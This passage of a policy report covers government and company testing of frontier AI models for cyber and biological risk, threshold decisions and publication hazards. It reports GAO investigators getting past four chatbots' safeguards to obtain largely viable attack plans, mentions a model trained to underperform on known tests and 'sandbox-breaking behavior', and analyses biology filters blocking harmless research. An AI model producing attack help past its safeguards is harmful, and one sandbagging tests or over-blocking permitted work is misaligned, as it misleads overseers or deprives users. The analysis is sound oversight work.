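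American developers of open models worry instead that exclusion from the framework will hurt them. Nolan reports that some argue customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including groups from the left and the right, wrote to Trump that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator.

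### Who checks the NSA

The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model with help from other officials, then decides which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and outsiders will not find out because the benchmark is secret.

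The NSA has some good arguments on its side. It knows more than almost anyone about how states break into computers, and it cannot publish a benchmark built on secret techniques without revealing them. It also has to consult several other officials, but this is a weak check because they all work for the same president and one person makes the decision. The agency also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, since it spies on foreign networks and could use such models as tools as well as face them as threats. NSPM-11, which Trump issued three days after the order, is meant to make the best frontier models widely available to national security staff.

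The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting an independent assessor between the developer and the deciding agencies. The Defense Department would choose assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, which are research organisations with long-term ties to a sponsoring agency. The federation gives as examples MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services the government wants to buy. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

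An extra assessor would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists says the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It also argues that they have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding.

Federally funded research and development centres sponsored by the Defense Department are independent of the companies, but much less so of the NSA, which is part of that department. An assessor that found an NSA benchmark was wrong would have to tell its sponsor's own intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that the long relationship with a sponsor is supposed to let such centres give independent and objective advice. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 of them, so the government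 could choose one with a sponsor outside the Defense Department. All but one of the Energy Department's national laboratories are such centres. They are more independent of the NSA, but some have closer ties to the companies.

### Laboratories as customers

Los Alamos has tested OpenAI's models and also uses them for research, including on its classified Venado computer. When NNSA announced the Venado launch in August 2025, it wrote that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications. It also mentioned earlier projects in which Los Alamos had assessed the models' reasoning. More such partnerships are likely, because Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to develop AI models with industry, according to CSIS.

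A laboratory that relies on an AI company's models for its work may hesitate to embarrass the company. It might tone down a report, or rush an evaluation of a model its scientists are waiting to use. Nothing on the public record shows that Los Alamos has done either, and it paid for the proinsulin trial with its own money.

The conflict of interest is also less direct than it looks. A finding that a model knows too much about weapons doesn't make it less useful to weapons scientists on a closed network, and may make it more useful. In an uplift trial, it is hard to say which way a friendly laboratory would lean, since a result that shows novices learning quickly makes the model look both more capable and more dangerous. Daily use also teaches staff how to get good work out of a model, which testers need to know. The greater risk is probably that the relationship influences what a laboratory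 publishes and how soon. It would help to have separate teams for testing and research, and to have a second laboratory that doesn't use the company's models repeat the important tests.

The Commerce centre has tried to avoid ties to companies, though this has had drawbacks. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. Burns moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but held the post for only four days. According to Tom's Hardware, The Washington Post found that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic during its dispute with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a strict rule against company ties would exclude much of the available talent.

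The centre's independence from the White House is now in doubt too. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried, critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The NSA's director must also consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among other officials, about covered models, so both men would be involved in both testing systems.

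### Bills that would make testing mandatory

No law makes the Commerce centre permanent or gives it a right to test models. Several proposals in Congress would change that. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian control, and Nolan quotes Trahan's argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Transformer's December survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares the FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

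MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal to have NIST write standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, including through chemical and biological threats, which the cyber-only benchmark leaves out. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check developers' safeguards before release. Companies would have to give the testers and auditors the access they need.

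A legal requirement to submit models for testing achieves little if the tester cannot keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this point about a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year. If all of its first 40 or so evaluations came after the August 2024 agreements, it completed about two a month. One human trial on the scale of Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would take nearly a fifth of its annual budget.

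## How findings lead to safeguards and release decisions

The voluntary testing agreements give governments no power to stop a release, so after a worrying result the developer usually decides what happens next. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. If the developer's test results show that a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds, the developer can train the model to refuse more requests, filter its answers, monitor accounts, restrict it to vetted users, or delay the release until the protections are ready.

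### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on tests and safeguards released with the model, defines the two thresholds that the company's framework sets in this field. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

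Anthropic applies stricter safeguards before it has proof that a model has reached the lower threshold. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model with these safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift. OpenAI has a comparable "High" level for biology and chemistry. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as having reached it.

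Anthropic changed the wording of the higher threshold in 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the older version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new chemical and biological weapons.

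The change may have affected Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If that help extended to new weapons, Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. The newer wording requires the model to replace an expert team's rarest member, so giving the team a lot of help isn't enough.

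### Why Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model bases its chemical and biological assessment largely on a comparison. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which was three weeks older and which Anthropic already treated as CB-1. The more detailed evidence is therefore in the Mythos 5.1 card, which reports these automated tests:

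| Test | Mythos 5.1's result | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades order screening | all criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | all criteria met for all 10 |

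The model reached the notable level on every test except the DNA screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop. The grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic concluded from the tests as a whole that the model "may cross" CB-1, and wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way.

None of these tests involved a novice at a laboratory bench, so the CB-1 label is a precaution rather than a measurement of uplift. It is sensible to risk inconveniencing researchers with an unnecessary restriction, because leaving a dangerous model unrestricted could contribute to a catastrophe.

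For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that check conversations as they happen and controls who is exempt from them. It also pays outsiders who report ways past the safeguards, looks for malicious users, prepares rapid responses to newly discovered weaknesses, and guards the models' weights against theft. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

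### Why Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2

The higher threshold depends more on human judgment. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, while a third gave it 0.

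No expert gave the model a 4, but the ratings varied widely and depended heavily on who was using it. A median can hide the cases that matter most, in which an attacker gets as much out of the model as the two satisfied chemists did.

Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise with the company Frontier Design. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

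This exercise comes closest, of all the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, to suggesting that a model can replace specialists. Frontier Design concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But only five teams took part, the specialists were not described as world leaders, and nobody had to make a plan work.

Anthropic based its decision on the model's weaknesses, which included a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some dose and yield figures were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. These weaknesses probably protect better against novices than against the well-resourced team in the CB-2 threat model, which would have experts to check the answers.

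Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about rare earths or about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In the rare earths group, 14 of the 16 people said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 13 of the 16 in the bacteriophage group.

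Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If both exercises had the same limit of 16 hours, or about two working days, the model's speed-up rose from roughly fourfold to sevenfold. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated one. The model also cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

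Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision highlights how much that decision depended on labour-intensive human evaluations.

Mowshowitz is right to ask for a trigger. Without one, the company that profits from the release decides what counts as too dangerous after seeing the results. A fixed score would be an imperfect trigger, since tests change and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. But Anthropic could at least state in advance that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would lead it to treat the next model as CB-2.

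The verdict on CB-2 made less practical difference because Anthropic had already been applying expanded biological safeguards to Mythos 5 and its successors, even though it judged those models to be below the threshold.

### Whether government testing contributed

Government testers used to be more visible in this part of Anthropic's work. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) lists biology red teaming with CAISI and testing by UK AISI, and the *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) again lists red teaming with CAISI.

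Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names only Frontier Design and METR as outside testers, though its wording does not rule out others. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and examined whether it could speed up AI research, not whether it could help with biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but does not report what the institute tested it for.

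The published evidence for both decisions therefore comes from Anthropic's own tests and from private experts. Government results may have influenced the decisions without this being disclosed, especially if the results were classified. The American centre was also no longer mentioned in these announcements from around the time the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, but there is no evidence that the two are connected.

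### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

Thresholds protect the public only if the safeguards they trigger can withstand attempts to bypass them. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested whether the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT could do so, without telling the companies. It published the results on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress.

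GAO chose the four American services because they are widely used, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a mass-casualty explosive attack, and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Neither scenario involved biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Investigators ran the test once on each service.

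Each of the four services at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. GAO investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The information covered targets and methods, and three of the services also suggested timing, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO did not disclose its prompts or which service produced which plan.

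GAO checked the plans through its own research, site visits and consultations with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and called them "largely viable". International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date when the event was not taking place. GAO did not test every instruction or claim that an attack would have succeeded.

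All four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the test, and Google noted that the tested models were older. OpenAI objected that the report did not clearly separate what ChatGPT supplied from what investigators had added. The company also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The result is encouraging but probably overstates the improvement, because a real attacker would change tactics after a refusal instead of repeating the same requests.

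Anthropic asked whether AI had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its investigation.

Anthropic's question concerns the difference between a viable plan and uplift. If the same investigators could have written an equally good plan in 14 hours with a search engine, the AI would have saved them two hours. If they would have needed two months, or could not have done it at all, the uplift would be very large. GAO had no group working without AI, so its result would look the same in all these cases. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans were viable partly because of their own work.

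GAO's work is much stronger as a test of safeguards. Someone outside the companies, using the services as any customer could, got past the protections on all four. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, said in a GAO video interview that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", FedScoop reports. Four tests are too few to rank the companies or estimate how often an attempt would succeed, and GAO accepted both limits.

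The companies' reactions after the conversations were also weak. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat history, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Even late detection has some value, because an attacker who has finished a plan would still have to obtain materials. But it prevents an attack only if the company tells the police or the attacker gives up. Hassan wants companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

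### Misuse that a developer has caught

Anthropic's own reports also provide evidence about these protections. Besides the five cases of possible biological misuse mentioned earlier, the company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

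These cases show that people try to misuse the models for weapons and that monitoring sometimes catches them, but not how many people it misses. A company could estimate that number by planting covert test users among its customers, much as GAO did. If its monitoring caught half of the planted users, and real attackers were equally easy to spot, five known cases would suggest about ten attempts in total. A catch rate of one in ten would suggest about 50.

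Intent is also hard to judge from a conversation, so a company that closes an account may not know whether the user was a terrorist or a scientist. Published counts of suspected misuse may therefore be higher or lower than the true number of attackers.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

Most people whose biology questions trigger a filter are probably not attackers, so Anthropic has released its strongest model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

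In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly because of its hacking ability. In June the company released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public with filters. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes Anthropic's admission that the filters would "sometimes catch harmless requests", though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

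That average doesn't show how unevenly the filter affects users. If one session in 100 concerned biological research and the filter interrupted every one of them, the model would be nearly useless for biologists' work, but those interruptions would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the filter "sometimes comically" broad.

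In August, Anthropic relaxed its filters, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 kept the August settings, the two cuts together would leave about 9% of the original blocks (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic considers the newer safeguards as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. If so, a large share of the earlier blocks gave no extra protection.

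When Fable 5.2's filter stops a biology question, the older Opus 5 answers it instead, so the researcher still gets help, but from a weaker model. Mowshowitz defended the first version of this scheme, arguing that without it Anthropic would not have released the stronger model to the public at all, and everyone would have had to use the weaker one for everything.

How much safety the switch adds depends on how different the models are. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asked why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters when Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology. Anthropic's figures show a small gap that reversed between versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the older version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the updated one.

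So for known pathogens, switching models may add little to Opus 5's own safeguards. It makes more sense as protection against the harder research needed to develop a new weapon, where Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker. The company later gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable.

Researchers blocked by these safeguards can ask for an exemption. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar policy for a biology and drug discovery model that OpenAI offers only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and oversight.

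Vetted access is better than blocking virologists or opening the model to everyone. It lets a company judge the person and the institution as well as the question. But it favours established institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have a good reason to use the model but no compliance office to fill in the forms.

It also moves some of the risk to the vetting process. A malicious employee of an approved laboratory would pass the check, and someone using a stolen account might too. Vetted users therefore still need monitoring, though their work can be interrupted less often than a stranger's.

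### Why open-weight models are different

All of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see what that person asks, cut off access or add a filter.

Mistakes in releasing an open-weight model also can't be undone. After GAO's test, the four companies could improve their safeguards for every customer at once. If GAO had found the same problem in an open-weight model, its developer could have published a safer version, but everyone who had downloaded the old one could have kept it. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which is why Anthropic counts protection against theft among its biological safeguards.

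A developer considering an open release has to judge the model by what it could do after others have modified it. A test with the model's refusals switched on would be nearly irrelevant. Testers would need to remove the refusals, train the model further on relevant material and give it specialised tools, including tools that might appear after its release.

Developers can filter documents that teach dangerous skills out of the training data, a safeguard that can still work after someone downloads the model. Filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the user has to supply missing knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge the model already has. But someone who has the removed documents can put them in a prompt or train the model further on them. A broad filter may also remove material that medical researchers need, and a capable model may infer some of the missing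 information.

Withholding specialised biological software may offer only limited protection. If a developer publishes a paper on a new protein-design tool, a coding agent may be able to rebuild the tool from the description. The protection depends on what the paper leaves out, such as training data, and on how much computing power it takes to rebuild the tool.

Open models also limit how much companies can reduce risk by restricting their own models. UK AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, though the gap in biology may be different. On ABC-Bench, the open model Kimi K2.5 outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on two of three tasks. Sonnet 4 was the smaller companion to Opus 4, the model Anthropic gave stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out dangerous uplift.

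This is only weak evidence that an open model has reached CB-1, because the benchmark covers just a few steps and Sonnet 4 was the less capable of the two models. But if open models are near that level, refusing a virologist's question about a known pathogen mainly stops people who won't or can't use an open model. That group may include many impulsive or unskilled attackers, so the refusal still has some value. Restrictions on help with new weapons are probably more valuable, as long as no open model can give the same help.

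## Why a test result can itself be a hazard

A test result that helps a developer choose safeguards can also help an attacker. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition does not settle whether to publish, because Bostrom deliberately leaves open how serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

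Three of Bostrom's categories matter most for tests of AI models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just from learning that something is possible, which may be all a skilled reader needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. There are many possible methods of attack, so a list of the ones that worry experts can save attackers a long search.

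### What a report can give away

The most obvious danger is that a report leaks the harmful content itself. If testers ask a model for a dangerous procedure, judge the answer correct, and print the transcript as evidence, their report contains a working procedure that an expert has confirmed. If the answer was wrong and the report includes the expert's corrections, readers get a more accurate procedure than the model could have given them.

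A report can also reveal which model to use. Suppose ten models are available, only one gives useful help, and testing each one takes a month. Someone who tried them in random order would need five and a half months on average to find the right one, and a published ranking would save most of that time. The real saving is probably smaller, because companies already advertise their models' abilities.

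Results broken down by stage show where a project is hardest. If most participants in a trial complete three stages and fail at the fourth, a reader planning the real project learns which skill to recruit for. Suppliers and police could use the same finding to decide where to put controls.

Finally, a report can show where safeguards are weak. Suppose an audit finds that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests on one subject but only 40% on a neighbouring one. An attacker who can use either subject could read the audit, switch to the second, and raise the chance of getting through on each attempt from 5% to 60%. A short delay before publication removes most of this hazard by giving the developer time to repair the filter. Delay does much less for a finding about the hardest stage of a project, because the finding remains true until that stage becomes easier.

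Even one sentence about a test result can be hazardous. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) identified the model. Neither disclosure described a flaw that anyone could use, but from the two together foreign intelligence services could learn that such an attack was worth trying and which model to use. The public also learned something important about the government's security.

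### Information that is "born secret"

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats some true information about nuclear weapons as dangerous no matter who holds it. The act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

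Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without seeing any secret document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. By their account, the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. Sharing Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to forbid publication in advance.

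In practice the doctrine is less absolute than its name suggests. Under the current rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Energy Department presumes that new information within the definition is secret until its classification director decides whether it should be. The director must consider whether the information would help terrorists or other states, whether it is already widely known, and whether the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

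Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract, and the department must announce the decision publicly, though without details. They seem to have done this rarely. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, lists cases involving a laser process for enriching uranium called SILEX, a similar laser technology and, according to a former classification director, some fusion technology from a private company in the early 1970s.

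### The Progressive case

In February 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. Morland said all of it came from unclassified sources, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

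On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren, of the federal court in western Wisconsin, forbade publication of the secret parts of the article (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*). He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he said it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was a French team in the late 1930s that left an elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction out of its equation, an error that no physicist noticed for about a year.

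Warren also reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct the damage to press freedom, but if he wrongly allowed publication, it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The argument is serious, but if officials apply it to every small risk of a very large disaster, they could use it to suppress almost any technical fact. Applying it therefore requires some estimate of how much a publication raises the risk.

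In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. Officials had declassified two secret reports by mistake, and for several years anyone could read them in the Los Alamos library. One contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In a second ruling, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and kept the ban. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them. The ruling was itself an attention hazard, because it named the three concepts and identified the one that had never appeared in public literature.

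The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

### Harmless facts that become secret together

The government argued in part that Morland had brought together concepts that nobody had published together before. The current rules cover this in two ways. Classification by association applies when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. Classification by compilation applies when the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large collection makes it sensitive, though each item is harmless.

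A set of test questions can raise the compilation problem. Even if each question is ordinary physics, the set shows what the weapons experts who chose it consider important. NNSA would have faced the same problem with the list of risk indicators it prepared for Anthropic.

Checking for dangerous combinations is much harder than checking facts one at a time. A report with 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The facts that form a dangerous combination may also be spread over reports from several organisations, each of which reviews only its own. AI models are good at connecting information scattered across documents, so reports that were safe to publish together a few years ago may not be safe now.

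Marking a model's answers can create a secret too. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in published material, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. If a model proposes 16 designs and an expert with a clearance marks one as correct, anyone who sees the mark learns which design to trust. An overall score can leak the same information. If a company submits a set of answers twice with one answer changed, it can tell from a change in the score which version was right. Testers can reduce this leak by limiting resubmissions and reporting scores in broad bands.

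### Text that a model generates

Zhang and Henderson think that a model which produced instructions for a nuclear bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources. They suggest that the law might treat open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model can filter its outputs, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If anyone could extract the information from an open model, some or all of its weights might be secret as soon as training put the information in them.

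No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI model, and it is unclear what a developer would have to know to break the law. According to Zhang and Henderson, Warren largely assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article was dangerous. They argue that a court could treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from AI. This would discourage testing, because a company that tested its model and published a worrying score would be supplying evidence against itself, while one that never ran the test could more easily plead ignorance.

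Free speech law is equally unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a language model's algorithms and the text people generate with it, but probably not its weights. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict a file of weights than a report that quotes the model.

It is also unclear how the Act treats guesses. The definition covers "all data" on weapon design and does not mention accuracy, but a model might give a thousand answers, only one of them right, with no sign of which. The procedure for private information requires a decision by the Secretary or deputy and a public notice, so it suits an occasional invention better than a system that writes millions of pages a day. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance. The largest companies can ask officials privately, but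 smaller developers may not know whom to ask.

### The bird flu papers

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The best-known attempt to withhold unclassified biological research relied on persuasion, and the reviewers reversed their position within four months.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The natural virus rarely infected humans but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, to review both papers. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication.

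In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the vote was unanimous. The government promised a secure way to give the details to people who needed them. A virologist interviewed by the science writer Carl Zimmer objected that scientific papers are meant to let others repeat the work, and that this one enabled nothing "except more experiments".

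The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications, by 12 votes to 6. The majority gave several reasons:

- The authors had clarified their results, and the mutations no longer seemed to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The board said that it would need to think again if the papers included information that could produce one.
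- New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains.
- Withholding the details could damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating.

Partial secrecy was harder to carry out because the promised system for controlled access still did not exist. The board also heard a classified security briefing, so outsiders cannot fully judge its decision. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, while the benefits would take longer because existing surveillance could not spot a dangerous strain in time. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* describes a complaint about the process. In April the health secretary and the director of NIH endorsed full publication, The Scientist reported, and both papers appeared that year.

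The reversal is a reason not to trust a small group's first impression of how dangerous a result is, since that impression could be too high or too low. It is a weaker reason to publish everything from an AI test, because flu researchers in many countries could use the list of mutations, while hardly anyone besides the developer and the government needs a transcript in which a model explains a dangerous procedure.

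The board also thought that funders and researchers should deal with such risks well before a paper is ready to print. Under a US policy released the same month, federal agencies had to review proposals for certain experiments on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Testers of AI models could similarly decide before a test which results they will publish, and would then be less tempted to withhold an embarrassing one.

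### The unilateralist's curse

Several organisations often hold the same sensitive finding, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well, because whoever is most optimistic about the benefits makes the decision.

Suppose five teams have a result that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. For N teams that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the formula is

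P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 20 teams, the chance rises to 88%. But if all the teams rely on the same faulty assessment, they will all be wrong together, and the chance stays at 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The teams can pool their evidence before anyone acts, though this may spread the hazardous information further. Each team can require a larger expected benefit before publishing, and this requirement should rise with the number of teams. Or the teams can defer to an institution or a majority vote. For a majority vote to go wrong in the five-team example, at least three teams would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is under 1%.

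The same arithmetic can also be an argument against secrecy. If any one of five agencies can block a useful report, and each has a 10% chance of blocking it wrongly, the public will not see it 41% of the time. A majority vote would also reduce this risk to under 1%, but security reviews often give each agency a veto.

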